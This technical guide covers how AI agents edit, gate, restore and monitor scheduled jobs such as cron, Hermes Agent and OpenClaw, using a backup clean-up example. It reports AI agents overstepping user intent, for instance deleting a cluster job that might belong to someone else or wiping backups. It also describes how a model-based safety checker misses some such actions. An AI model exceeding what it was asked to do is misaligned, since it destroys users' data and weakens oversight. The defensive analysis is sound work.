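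Rehearsing the clean-up job by hand is either uninformative or dangerous. On the morning of 2 December, the job would find no expired backups and finish successfully, even if the script were looking in an empty folder. A week after the last clean-up, it would delete about seven real backups. Neither run would test the ten dates in January, because a run started by hand bypasses the schedule.

A better rehearsal uses a folder of dummy files, some with dates more than 30 days old, and an account that cannot write to the real backups. The restricted account is as important as the dummy files, because with one, Guillemot's test would have produced an error message instead of deleting his home directory.

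## What should be checked before a change is saved and before a job runs?

An agent can read a list of ten January dates and still save the schedule that produced them. A write-time gate takes that decision away from the agent. To judge more than syntax, the gate needs a short statement of what the user wanted, such as "once a month, on the first Monday", along with the edit itself. It can then make these checks in order:

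| Check | If the edit fails |
| --- | --- |
| The edit refers to exactly one stored job | Reject it and list the candidates |
| Every field has a valid value | Reject it and name the field |
| The number and spacing of coming runs fit the stated intention | Reject it and return the dates |
| The paths, credentials and output target exist | Reject it, or store the job paused |
| The payload complies with policy | Reject it, or ask a person |
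| A full copy of the old definition exists | Save one before going on |

If the edit passes every check, the scheduler saves it. None of the schedulers described so far appears to run the whole sequence. Hermes Agent makes several of the checks, but its manual doesn't mention comparing a job's dates with what the user intended.

### Identifying the job

On the server in the earlier example, "the backup job" could mean either the nightly backup or the clean-up. Suppose the owner wants the clean-up to run monthly, but the agent reschedules the nightly backup instead. The new schedule is valid and has the right dates, so only the identification check could catch the mistake. The clean-up would still run every night, and whenever two first Mondays are five weeks apart, it would delete the last backup three or four days before the next one is made. That would first happen in early April 2027.

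Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

Hermes guards against part of this problem. Its commands for changing a job accept either the job's ID or its name, and an exact ID takes priority. If a name matches several jobs, Hermes rejects the command and lists their IDs, so the agent has to choose one. This doesn't help if the agent gives the wrong job's name and no other job shares it.

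Requiring the agent to read a job before changing it also makes that mistake less likely. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a gate that blocks changes to any record the agent hasn't read in the current session. OpenClaw's job list leaves out payloads, so this rule would require the agent to fetch the full job before editing it, and the agent would then see whether the command makes backups or deletes them. Lines in a crontab have no IDs, so there the gate can require that the new table differ from the old one in exactly one line.

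### Valid fields and the right dates

Hermes rejects a job if its working folder doesn't exist, its time zone isn't a recognised name or its script lies outside the permitted folder. Editing the job file directly bypasses these checks. If the file contains a faulty time zone, Hermes logs a warning and uses the user's default zone, according to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*. The job may then run at the wrong hour.

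When the agent proposes `0 2 1-7 * 1` for the clean-up on 2 December, every field is valid, so the gate lists the coming runs. First Mondays are 28 or 35 days apart, so the gate can require one run in each month and at least 28 days between runs. The first two runs of the proposed schedule are on 3 and 4 December, so the gate rejects the edit and returns the dates to the agent.

The corrected cron line would also fail a gate that reads only the time fields, because that gate would count seven runs in January. The gate could send the line to a person for approval. Alternatively, the agent could use the equivalent systemd timer, which lists the right dates, but the agent would also have to remove the old cron line. Otherwise the nightly clean-up would keep running alongside the new one.

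Comparing dates also protects against errors in documentation. Nous Research's main manual gives `30m` as a schedule that repeats every 30 minutes, but *Cron Internals* and Nous Research's *Cron Troubleshooting* define it as a single run 30 minutes from now. The troubleshooting guide also warns that Hermes may silently treat a badly formatted schedule as a one-off. An agent that relied on the wrong page could create a monitoring job that runs once and disappears. A syntax check would accept that job, but a list of its coming runs would reveal the error.

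The stated intention has to come from the user's request. If the agent derives it from the cron expression, the gate will miss any mistake in that expression. Ordinary code should then calculate the dates. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (2025) tested language models on finding and interpreting time expressions in text. The models scored more than 10 percentage points higher when they wrote code for each expression than when they gave the dates directly. Those models are now old, but even with code they averaged only 62% accuracy, so a gate should show the user the interpreted intention as well as the dates.

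### Paths, policy and the saved copy

For the clean-up job, the gate would confirm that `/usr/local/bin/prune-backups` and `/srv/backups` exist and that the crontab's owner has permission to use them. Some products postpone part of this check. Hermes, for example, looks up most delivery targets only when a run is due, so a user can name a Slack channel before connecting Slack, but a mistyped channel can go unnoticed until the first run.

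When an agent creates or updates a scheduled job, Hermes also scans the job's prompt for dangerous patterns. It blocks hidden Unicode characters, attempts to open a back door through SSH (a remote login system) and obvious attempts to send secrets elsewhere. One rule blocks any `curl` request that builds its authorization header from a secret variable, even if the request goes to GitHub. Nous Research suggests using GitHub's own command-line tool instead, or moving the request into a script. The scan therefore limits what a prompt may contain more than what the job may do. A prompt such as "clear out backups we no longer need" would probably pass because it contains none of these patterns.

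Before saving the change, the gate confirms that it has a complete copy of the old definition. It should also compare this copy with the stored job one last time. If someone else has edited the job in the meantime, the gate has checked an outdated version and must start again.

### Creating a job in a paused state

When a gate can't approve a new job by itself, it can save the job as paused and leave the approval to a person. Creating the job and then pausing it with a separate command is risky because Hermes checks for due jobs every 60 seconds and may start a run between the two commands. The job also stays active if the pause command fails.

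With `--paused`, Hermes avoids this race by locking the job file and writing the definition, the paused state and a reason together. If the agent gives no reason, Hermes stores "Created paused; awaiting operator approval."

This pause prevents accidents but doesn't enforce approval, because the tool that lets the agent create a paused job also lets it resume one. If a person must approve the job, the owner has to prevent the agent from resuming it or starting it manually.

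### Checking again when the run is due

A job that was valid when the agent saved it can break before it runs. A password may expire, or someone may move a folder. A monthly job leaves plenty of time for such changes between runs.

Hermes's fire-time gate catches some of these faults by checking that:

- the model provider's key is available;
- any attached skills, which are packages of stored instructions, have the commands and credentials they need;
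- the delivery platform is known and has credentials;
- each external tool server named in the job provides at least one tool.

When Hermes blocks a run, it sets the job's status to `blocked_config`. It doesn't repeat its alert every minute, and the next healthy run clears the status, so a later fault triggers a new alert.

The separate status lets the owner see whether the job has done anything. After `blocked_config`, the agent hasn't started, so the owner can correct the setting and run the job again. After `error`, the agent may have done part of its work. After `delivery_failed`, the work is complete but the output didn't arrive, and running the job again would repeat the work.

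If a tool server worked earlier and is only reconnecting after a network failure, Hermes runs the job with the tools it has, but it blocks the run if the server has never connected or someone has revoked its credentials. Users can turn the validation off with `preflight: false`, but a misconfigured job then starts and fails partway through.

A single alert is easy to miss, as GitLab's rejected emails showed. `hermes cron doctor` is a second way to find the fault. It reports active jobs whose last run didn't succeed, along with missing scripts and working folders, without changing anything. If the owner runs it every day, it can reveal a missing folder weeks before a monthly job needs it.

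These checks don't consider what the job will do, so the clean-up needs one of its own. The owner can put these lines at the top of its script:

```
recent=$(find /srv/backups -type f -size +0 -mtime -1 -print -quit)
[ -n "$recent" ] || { echo "No new backup; clean-up stopped" >&2; exit 1; }
```

The check stops the clean-up unless the folder contains a non-empty file less than 24 hours old. If the nightly backup failed as GitLab's did, the clean-up wouldn't run, and the last good copy would survive. The check doesn't prove that the new backup is usable, since a damaged file can also be recent and non-empty.

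Hermes supports similar checks for agent jobs. A script can run first and print `{"wakeAgent": false}` to skip the agent. Hermes treats this as a normal quiet run, so a script that finds a fault needs another way to alert the owner.

Checks made just before a job runs can't replace the gate before a change is saved. On each of the ten January dates, the folder and a new backup would exist, so the clean-up would proceed. Only one of those runs was intended, but the owner is unlikely to be awake at 02:00 to say so.

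### Warnings and refusals

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which monitors and repairs cloud systems, warns users if a task's custom cron expression runs more often than every 30 minutes and its end date is more than a day away. Users can still create the task, according to Microsoft's *Create and Edit Scheduled Tasks*. The concern is mainly cost. In *3 Ways to Get More from Azure SRE Agent*, Microsoft employee dchelupati (2026) points out that a task that checks for changes every two minutes runs 720 times a day and may usually find nothing new.

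Other products reject such schedules. Anthropic's cloud tasks have a minimum interval of one hour, so the service rejects `*/30 * * * *`. Splunk, a data platform, lets administrators set a minimum interval for each user role and for each type of action that a search triggers, according to Splunk's *Scheduled search frequency limits*.

A warning makes sense when an unusual schedule may be right, such as a check every five minutes during an outage. But it works only if someone reads it and can act on it. Microsoft documents the warning as part of a form, but users can also create tasks by chatting with the agent. Even if the agent receives the warning in chat, it may create the task anyway. The form does block the harmless mistake of saving without changes, by disabling the Save button until the user edits at least one field.

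When an agent submits an unusual schedule, a gate can reject it, return the warning as the reason, and accept the schedule only after a person confirms it. This doesn't catch wrong schedules that run infrequently. Ten clean-ups in a month would pass every limit described here, so the gate also needs to check the schedule against what the user intended.

### Checks in code and checks by a model

Code is best for checks with a definite answer, such as whether an ID exists or how many times a job will run in January. Reddy and colleagues tested this kind of check on an agent handling simulated airline bookings. Four gates read the proposed change and the current database, then allowed or rejected the change. Without the gates, 78% of the agent's failures left incorrect data and produced no error message, much as a bad schedule edit does.

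The gates raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-4o mini, from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test. One gate produced nearly all of the small model's improvement, and all 161 of its rejections were correct. Only 5% of another gate's rejections were correct.

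The weak gate applied its rule consistently, but the rule was poor. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly warns that deterministic rules aren't necessarily correct and recommends testing them with scenarios that other people wrote.

Rules that a model writes need even more testing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to turn written policies into rules that code could enforce. One rule required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else but also blocked the authentication tools, so the agent could never proceed. An automatic check found structural defects like this in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules.

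After repairs, the remaining rules reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for airlines and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. These figures depend on how Yu and colleagues interpreted the policies. Under a looser reading of the airline rule on customer confirmation, the starting share was 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

Yu and colleagues also replayed their rules on recordings of an unrestricted agent. During development, this exposed a rule that blocked 95.9% of the calls it covered in successful runs. A scheduler's owner can likewise test a new gate on past edits that turned out well. If the gate blocks any of them, its rules may be faulty.

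A model can check things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether "the backup job" probably meant the clean-up, or whether a prompt leaves too much to the agent. Claude Code's auto mode uses a model this way to approve or block actions. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

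In Anthropic's tests from March 2026, the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to "tidy up the backup jobs" may not have agreed to delete one.

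Newer results are better, though not directly comparable. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the checker blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. In a separate test with synthetic attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Anthropic ran or commissioned these tests on its own product. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89% rate may not hold for a schedule like `0 2 1-7 * 1`, which looks harmless.

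Model checks are also slower than coded rules. Yu and colleagues rebuilt an existing system that uses a model to check each data-changing call, and found that it added 74% to the average run time. Their own coded rules took microseconds.

Hiding information from the model also limits what it can check. Anthropic's checker doesn't receive the results of the agent's tools, so it can't check whether the agent looked up a job ID or invented it. Code can search the stored jobs for that ID. The gate should therefore run the coded checks first and let the model flag further problems, but never let the model's approval override a rejection by code.

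### When a check cannot decide

When a gate crashes or can't read the data it needs, it can either block the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open so that a bug in a gate doesn't block legitimate work. A wrong booking harmed nobody in their simulation, but for a job that deletes backups, a broken gate that lets every edit through offers no protection when the owner most needs it.

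If a gate can't check an edit before saving it, rejecting the edit usually causes few problems, because the old job remains in place. But rejecting an edit meant to stop a harmful job keeps that job running, so the agent should always be able to pause a job, even when the gate can't check anything else.

If a check fails closed when a job is due, the job misses that run. When Hermes can't write to its job store, perhaps because the disk is full, it skips any job whose run it can't record, because the same job might otherwise run again after the disk recovers. Once Hermes can write again, each recurring job that is still due normally runs once, even if it missed several runs. By default, Hermes runs a job even if it can't protect the run from a restart of its own service, but users can set `require_restart_safe_scope: true` to make it skip the job and record an error instead.

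Strict gates can also block a lot of legitimate work. In one set of tests in *LEANGUARD* (2026), 13% of the calls that a rule-based gate stopped were stopped only because they used tools whose effects it couldn't model, such as general shell commands. An agent normally changes a crontab through the shell, so a gate like this could block every cron edit, good or bad. A dedicated job-editing tool, with separate fields for the schedule and the command, would give the gate something it can check.

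False alarms add up over long runs. If each of a run's 50 actions independently had a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 18% of runs would have at least one false alarm. Claude Code lets the agent try another approach after a block, so one false alarm rarely ends the work. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user. In a run without a user interface, it ends the process, which can leave a scheduled job half finished.

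Whether a missed run is acceptable depends on the job. If the gate wrongly stops the monthly clean-up, the server keeps about 30 extra backups until the next run, which is harmless if the disk has room. If it wrongly stops the nightly backup, a day's data may have no copy. When the check itself fails, the clean-up should stop, but a backup that only adds new files should still run and alert the owner.

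## How can an edited or deleted job be restored?

An agent or its user can reverse a bad edit by restoring the job's old definition, if someone still has a copy. This doesn't undo anything the job has already done.

### Operations and their inverses

Most operations on a job have an obvious inverse, but the inverse may not bring everything back.

| Operation | Inverse | Job ID | Run history and stored output | Next run time |
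| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create | Delete the job | Gone | May be lost, if the job has already run | None |
| Edit | Edit it back to the saved values | Same | Kept | Recalculated |
| Pause | Resume it | Same | Kept | May be immediate |
| Resume | Pause it | Same | Kept, including any catch-up run | None until someone resumes it |
| Delete | Create it again from a saved definition | New | Lost, or no longer attached to the job | Recalculated |

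Recreating a deleted job gives it a new ID, which can break other jobs. Hermes Agent stores each job's output under that job's ID, and one job can read another's latest output through a setting called `context_from`. If an agent deletes and recreates a job that collects news, the job that summarises the news may still refer to the old ID. A Hermes job can also read its own last output to avoid repeating itself. A recreated job has no earlier output under its new ID, so its first report may repeat old stories.

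Recreating a job can also change its next run time. A cron expression gives the same run times no matter when the job is created, but an interval counts from a starting point. If a Hermes job set to `every 1d` usually runs at 09:00 and an agent recreates it at 15:00, it will probably run at 15:00 from then on.

Products differ in what else they remove when a job is deleted. When a Hermes job deletes itself during a run, Hermes delivers the final answer but removes the folder that held the job's earlier output, according to Nous Research. Solace Agent Mesh, a platform for running agents, deletes a task's execution history along with the task, according to Solace's *Scheduling Tasks (Experimental)*. DG's *Scheduling tasks for the AI Agent* warns users of the website builder B12 that they can't undo a deletion, and advises them to edit the schedule if they only want to pause a task.

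Claude's products keep more of a deleted task. When a user deletes a task in the desktop app, the app archives its past sessions and leaves the prompt file on disk. Past sessions of a deleted cloud task stay in the user's session list. In both cases, the user can read what the job did but has to rebuild its schedule and other settings.

Some operations change jobs indirectly, so the step that reverses the change is easy to miss. According to OpenClaw, archiving one of its chat sessions disables every job tied to that session, and restoring the session doesn't enable them again. Someone has to enable each job by hand, which requires a list of the jobs that were active before. The default job list shows only enabled jobs, so an agent that omits the `--all` option may conclude that a disabled job is gone and create a duplicate.

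### Saving the old definition first

Prior-state capture means saving a job's full definition before changing it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint that mainly proposes a scale of how reversible an agent's actions are, sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the old state in full, whoever undoes the change must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A job edit usually meets the third condition until the job runs, so the first two need the most care.

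A full record is larger than it looks. According to Nous Research, a Hermes job record includes the prompt, schedule, attached skills, delivery target, repeat limit, model, provider and script. But it refers to skills and scripts by name, so a complete copy needs those files as well. In OpenClaw, the agent can save the output of `openclaw automations get <jobId>`. For cron, the agent can save the whole table:

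```
crontab -l > before.cron
```

Even with a perfect copy of a job, an agent can't fully restore it if it lacks permission to change some of the settings. In Hermes, a user can tie a job to a particular model, but the agent's scheduling tool can only tie it to the current main model, and only if the user asks. The tool can't set a job's reasoning effort at all. If the agent deletes a job with those settings, a user has to restore them.

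The copy also has to be stored where the same mistake can't destroy it. Suppose the agent saves `before.cron` in `/srv/backups` on 2 December. The corrected monthly clean-up keeps the file on 7 December but deletes it on 4 January, when it is more than 30 days old. Crane says that one request at PocketOS deleted both the database and its backups. A safer place is a folder or remote repository where the agent can add files but can't change or delete them.

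An untested copy may be incomplete, or the agent's account may be unable to install it. For a crontab, the agent can test both before making the edit:

```
crontab before.cron && crontab -l | diff -u before.cron -
```

This test installs the saved table over an identical one, so the schedule doesn't change, and prints nothing if the restore worked. It should run immediately after the copy is made, because it will erase any edit someone else makes in between. In Hermes, the agent can test a restore by creating a second job from the saved values with `--paused`, comparing the two records and deleting the extra job.

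If the agent can't save a copy, it shouldn't make the edit. Waghmare and Sufi require a confirmed copy before the change, and in all 12 of their tests where no copy was available, the edit didn't go ahead.

### Crontab copies, manifests and edit histories

Saving a crontab takes one command and copies every job in the table, along with the comments and variables. The copy doesn't record who made a change or why, and installing it replaces the whole table, including jobs that nobody meant to change.

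A version-controlled manifest is a file that describes the intended jobs, kept in a system such as Git that records each change with its author, date and reason. Kubernetes suits this well because people already write CronJobs as text files. They can restore an old version by taking it from Git and applying it to the cluster.

Cai (2026), in *Declarative Change Propagation*, a blog post written with the help of his OpenClaw agent, describes a system he built after small changes to scheduled jobs kept leaving prompts and instructions out of date. He edits a manifest first, and a script copies the new settings into the files that depend on them. A second script checks that everything agrees and reports mismatches, such as a job that names the wrong Discord channel for its reports. He then commits the manifest and the other files together.

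Cai notes that his check covers only the files he tracks, so someone can still change a live job directly, and the check will report the change only afterwards. His export leaves out one-off reminders on purpose, so restoring from it wouldn't bring them back. With any manifest, reverting the file doesn't change the live scheduler until someone applies the old version.

An edit history inside the scheduler would be more convenient, because it could record every change however someone made it. The manuals for Hermes, OpenClaw, Solace and Claude Code describe histories of runs, which don't help to restore a job's definition. OpenClaw also logs the management requests that administrators make through its agent. Each entry gives the method and whether it succeeded, so a reader can tell that someone updated a job but can't recover the old settings. OpenClaw keeps finished runs for only seven days,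 so a monthly job has no run history for most of the month.

Saving the crontab before each edit is probably enough for one server with a few jobs. A manifest is worth maintaining once several people or agents edit the same jobs, because it lets them reverse one change and keep the others.

### Editing in place or recreating the job

Editing a job is normally better than deleting and recreating it, because editing keeps the job's ID, history and stored output. Hermes, OpenClaw, Solace and the Claude desktop app support editing.

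Claude Code's session scheduler has no restore tool, only `CronCreate`, `CronList` and `CronDelete`. `CronList` shows each task's schedule and prompt, so Claude can copy both before deleting a task and use them to recreate it. But Anthropic explained in October 2026 that Claude Code derives each task's start delay from its ID, so a recreated daily task could begin up to half an hour earlier or later than before. Recreating a task also restarts its seven-day expiry period, so if Claude recreates a task on the sixth day to correct a typo, the task gets another week.

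Recreating a cloud task can break programs outside Claude. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, which uses an earlier name for cloud tasks, explains that a monitoring or deployment system can start a task through the task's own web address and secret token. Both are tied to the task's ID, and Anthropic shows the token only once. After recreating the task, the user has to generate a new token on the website and update every system that used the old one. The new task also has access to all the user's connected services by default. If the user had removed Slack and email from the old task, they have to remove them again from the new one.

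In the desktop app, each task has its own list of tools the user has approved. A recreated task probably starts with an empty list, so its first overnight run may stop at a permission prompt and wait until morning.

Cai reports one case in which only recreating the jobs worked. After he switched models, several edited jobs had the right settings but kept failing as if they still had the old ones. He created new jobs, ran them immediately, and only then considered the fault fixed. This is one person's account, with little technical detail, but it is a good reason to check the first run after an edit, and recreating the job makes sense if a correct edit has no effect.

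### A safe order for replacing a job

When an agent does have to replace a job, the order of the steps decides what happens if one of them fails. Deleting first can leave no job at all. This order is safer:

1. Save the old definition.
2. Create the new job paused.
3. Read back the stored definition, compare it with the intended one and list its run dates.
4. Disable the old job.
5. Enable the new job, and update any jobs or programs that refer to the old ID.
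6. Delete the old job after the new one has run correctly.

If the agent stops anywhere in the first three steps, the old job keeps running as before. A run can be missed between disabling the old job and enabling the new one, when neither is active. That gap should last only seconds, but the agent shouldn't make the switch at 01:59 for a job due at 02:00. Enabling the new job first would close the gap, but both jobs might then run, which is harmless for a backup but could charge customers twice if the job handles billing.

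How long to keep the old job depends on the schedule. For the monthly clean-up, one successful run isn't much evidence that the new schedule is correct, because even the faulty `0 2 1-7 * 1` runs on the first Monday. The owner should keep the old definition, disabled, at least until the new job has run on one month's first Monday and then stayed idle until the next month's.

In Hermes, the agent should refer to jobs by ID while the old and new jobs both exist, in case they share a name. In Solace, the "Run Now" button works only for enabled tasks, so nobody can rehearse a new task while it is disabled. Claude Code's session tools have no paused state, so the agent should create the new task, check it in the list and then delete the old one. If the session already holds its maximum of 50 tasks, the agent will have to delete one first.

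Cron has no pause command, but a `#` at the start of a line turns it into a comment, which cron ignores. The agent can add the new line as a comment, check it, and then install a table with the old line commented out and the new one active. Installing a table replaces the whole table, so the swap takes one step and there is no time when neither line is active.

### When someone else has edited the job since

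At 10:00 on 2 December, the agent saves the crontab as `before.cron` and installs the faulty clean-up schedule. At 15:00, a colleague who shares the account adds a job that renews the website's security certificate. At 17:00, the owner notices the wrong dates and asks the agent to undo its edit. The command `crontab before.cron` would restore the original clean-up schedule, but it would also remove the certificate job without warning. Nobody might notice until the certificate expires weeks later. If the colleague had deleted a job instead, the same command would bring it back.

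Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of situation with text files. They made an edit on behalf of an agent, sometimes followed it with a second person's edit, and then tried to undo the first. They compared three ways of doing so:

- restoring the whole saved file, whatever had happened since;
- restoring it only if nobody had changed the file after the agent;
- a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, then tries to remove only the agent's change.

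They used four versions of a file, which differed in character set and line endings. Four situations and three methods gave 48 observations.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit erased | No restore; later edit kept | Agent's edit removed; later edit kept |
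| Someone edits the same line | Later edit erased | No restore; later edit kept | No restore; later edit kept |

In the fourth situation, no saved copy was available, so the agent never made its edit. The results in the table were the same for all four versions of the file, so restoring the whole file erased later work in all eight cases where there was any.

The number 48 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The four versions were nearly the same file, so the experiment is closer to one demonstration of each situation. Overwriting a file predictably removes what was in it. The more useful result is that the two careful methods kept the later edit every time, though they often left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix.

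A crontab is harder to merge than separate paragraphs because its jobs are often on neighbouring lines. Merge tools such as Git's commonly report a conflict when two people change adjacent lines, even if the changes concern different jobs. Restoring only the changed line is simpler. The agent fetches the current table, checks that the exact line it wrote appears once, replaces it with the old line and confirms that nothing else differs before installing the result. In the example, this restores the clean-up job and keeps the certificate job.

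A rollback in version control can still remove the wrong change. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague committed work after the agent's commit. In both trials, resetting to Git's `HEAD~1`, the commit before the latest one, took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. An agent that reverts a change to a manifest should therefore name the commit to reverse.

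Undoing the creation of a job can cause the same problem. When Waghmare and Sufi's agent created a database table and someone else added a row, deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the row. Similarly, if a colleague has started using a job that an agent created, deleting the job restores the scheduler but loses the colleague's changes. A test that only compares the result with the original state would pass in both cases.

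### Conditional writes

A conditional write makes a change only if the current value is still the one the writer expects. If a scheduler kept its jobs in a database table, undoing the agent's edit could look like this:

```
UPDATE jobs SET schedule = '0 2 * * *'
WHERE name = 'prune-backups' AND schedule = '0 2 1-7 * 1';
```

The second line limits the change to a clean-up job that still has the agent's schedule. If someone has already corrected the schedule, no row matches and the command does nothing. The agent must check how many rows changed, because zero means the undo didn't happen.

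Waghmare and Sufi tested restoring an agent's edit in SQLite, a small database that many programs use to store data. The agent's update took effect immediately, so the database's `ROLLBACK` command had nothing to reverse. A conditional update with the saved value restored the row in all four trials where it hadn't changed since the agent's update, including two where someone had changed a different row. When someone had changed the same row, the conditional update matched nothing and left the newer value alone.

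This is an illustration of the method rather than a command to use on a real product. OpenClaw keeps its jobs in SQLite, for example, but tells users to change them through its command line or API. A cautious agent can get part of the same protection by fetching the job just before the restore and comparing it with the version it last wrote. For a crontab, with the agent's version saved as `after.cron`:

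```
crontab -l | cmp -s - after.cron && crontab before.cron
```

This restores the old table only if the current one is exactly what the agent installed. Unlike the database command, it checks and writes in two steps, so an edit that a colleague saves in between could be lost. A lock would prevent that only if everyone who edits the table used it. Waghmare and Sufi made all their later edits one after another, so they couldn't measure how often simultaneous edits cause a problem. The risk will rarely matter on a table that two people edit a few times a month, but it could if several agents manage the same jobs.

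### Resuming a job can start it

Resuming a paused job can start a run at once, so pausing may not be the safest way to stop a mistake. Suppose the clean-up is a Hermes job. The owner notices the faulty schedule on 2 December and pauses the job, which was due at 02:00 the next morning. On 4 December, the owner resumes it, intending to correct the schedule right after. Hermes has kept the missed time in the job's record, so within a minute it starts a catch-up run, and the clean-up deletes backups that the owner wanted to keep until Monday.

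The owner should therefore correct the schedule while the job is still paused. That probably recalculates the next run time, but Nous Research confirms this only for time zone changes. Setting `--grace-minutes 0` makes Hermes skip missed runs of a cron schedule. A job created with `--paused` has no earlier run time to catch up on, so resuming it schedules the next future run.

The manual is inconsistent about `cron.catch_up_missed: false`, the setting that turns off catch-up runs for all jobs. One passage says Hermes will log a skipped run when someone resumes a job, and another says the setting doesn't change what resuming does. Anyone who relies on the setting should test it with a harmless job. Hermes also has an emergency stop, `hermes pause`, that holds back every scheduled job. When the user lifts the stop, Hermes catches up on all the work that came due in the meantime, so the user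 should pause any job that mustn't run late before lifting it.

In Kubernetes, users can prevent old missed runs from starting by setting a deadline before resuming the job. With `startingDeadlineSeconds: 200`, Kubernetes skips any run that is more than 200 seconds late. Anthropic says that when a user reopens a Claude Code session, recurring tasks don't make up for runs they missed while the session was closed.

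### An old snapshot can repeat a completed run

Hermes keeps all its jobs in one file, `jobs.json`, which holds both their definitions and records of what has run. Suppose a backup program copies the file at 01:00 on Monday 7 December, when the clean-up is due at 02:00. The job runs on time, and at 10:00 someone restores the copy to undo an unrelated edit. The restored file still lists the clean-up as due at 02:00 and has no record of the run, so the scheduler would start it again. Repeating a clean-up does little damage, but sending invoices twice would do more.

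Hermes guards against this by keeping a ledger of runs in a separate database, `executions.db`, which records exactly when each scheduled run was due. Before starting a job, Hermes checks the ledger for a completed run with the same due time. If it finds one, it skips the repeat and moves a recurring job on to its next date. This works even if the original run started late.

Nous Research says plainly that the check doesn't guarantee that a job's effects happen only once. Several kinds of run leave no proof of completion:

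- A run that failed or stopped partway doesn't count as completed, even if it had already sent half the invoices.
- A run that someone started by hand doesn't count as the scheduled one.
- Older entries may lack a due time, and Hermes removes old history after a while.
- If the ledger is unavailable, there is nothing to check.

Restoring the ledger from an old backup also erases the record that would have prevented a second run. This is easy to do by accident because Hermes includes the ledger in its quick backups. Someone who restores both files from the same backup returns the job to "due at 02:00", so it may run again.

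Restoring only the affected job's definition is safer. The agent can use `hermes cron edit` to put back the schedule, prompt and other settings, and leave Hermes to manage the next run time and last result. If the job has to be recreated, its repeat limit should be the number of runs it had left, so a job that has used three of its five runs should get a limit of two.

Editing `jobs.json` by hand is riskier. Nous Research warns that such edits can fail silently when a safety setting blocks the file. If the edit leaves an entry in the wrong format, Hermes drops the entry when it next loads the file, so an attempt to restore one job may delete another.

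## What can be repaired after a bad job has run?

Suppose that on 2 December, while changing the clean-up job's schedule, the agent also edited the job's script and typed a retention period of 3 days instead of 30. At 02:00 the next morning the job ran once and deleted about 27 nightly backups. Restoring the old schedule and script corrects later runs but doesn't recover the deleted backups.

The server still works and the last few nights' backups remain, but the owner can no longer go back further than that. If someone discovers a week later that a bug has been damaging customer records since mid-November, there will be no clean copy to restore. Nobody can recreate the missing backups, because they held the data as it stood on those nights.

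### A holding area with a time limit

The owner could have reversed the mistake if the script had moved old backups instead of deleting them:

```
find /srv/backups -type f -mtime +30 -exec mv -t /srv/holding {} +
```

A second job can then permanently delete files that have been in `/srv/holding` for 14 days. With this setup, the same typo would have moved the 27 backups there on 3 December, and the owner could have moved them back until 17 December.

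The second job is easy to get wrong because moving a file doesn't change the date its contents were last modified. If the job used `-mtime +13` to find files at least 14 days old, it would immediately delete about 17 of the 27 backups, because those were already that old when they were moved. On most Linux file systems, `-ctime +13` works because moving a file updates its ctime. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the second job, since another mistake could shorten the 14 days to one.

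The holding area takes up disk space, about 14 extra backups' worth if the clean-up runs every night. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general version for commands written by a language model. In this design, a command changes files directly while the system saves the old versions in a separate layer. Restoring the layer undoes the command, and discarding it makes the change permanent, which the paper compares to emptying a recycle bin.

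One proposal discards the oldest layers automatically when disk space runs low. For scheduled jobs, keeping each layer for a fixed period is easier to rely on, because otherwise one job that writes a lot of data overnight could use up the space, and earlier changes could no longer be undone.

Keeping backups for 14 days helps only if someone notices the mistake within that time. If the owner of a monthly job doesn't check it until the next run, four or five weeks later, the backups will be gone.

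### Noticing in time

Because a job that doesn't run produces no error, Hermes Agent compares each job's next run time with the clock. If that time is more than 15 minutes in the past, `hermes cron status` marks the run as overdue, which usually means the scheduler has stopped, according to Nous Research. A deleted job has no next run time, so it can't become overdue. To catch deletions in either Hermes Agent or plain cron, a job can send a message to an outside monitoring service after each successful run, and the service can alert the owner when a message is late.

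Hermes counts how many times in a row a job runs and fails. After three failures, it adds a suggestion to fix, pause or remove the job. A monthly job would take three months to reach that count, but Hermes also sends an alert the first time an error occurs. If the same error continues, it sends reminders at most every six hours by default. A user can acknowledge an error to stop the reminders, but this permanently silences that error for that job, even if the job recovers before the error returns. An owner who acknowledges a "disk full" error in December would get no alert if it recurred in March.

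A job can also finish its work but fail to deliver the result. Hermes leaves delivery failures out of its failure count. For each run, OpenClaw stores the result of the work in `status` and the result of the whole run, normally including delivery, in `completionStatus`. If a report never reaches Slack, `status` is `ok` and `completionStatus` is `failed`, so a monitoring script should read `completionStatus`.

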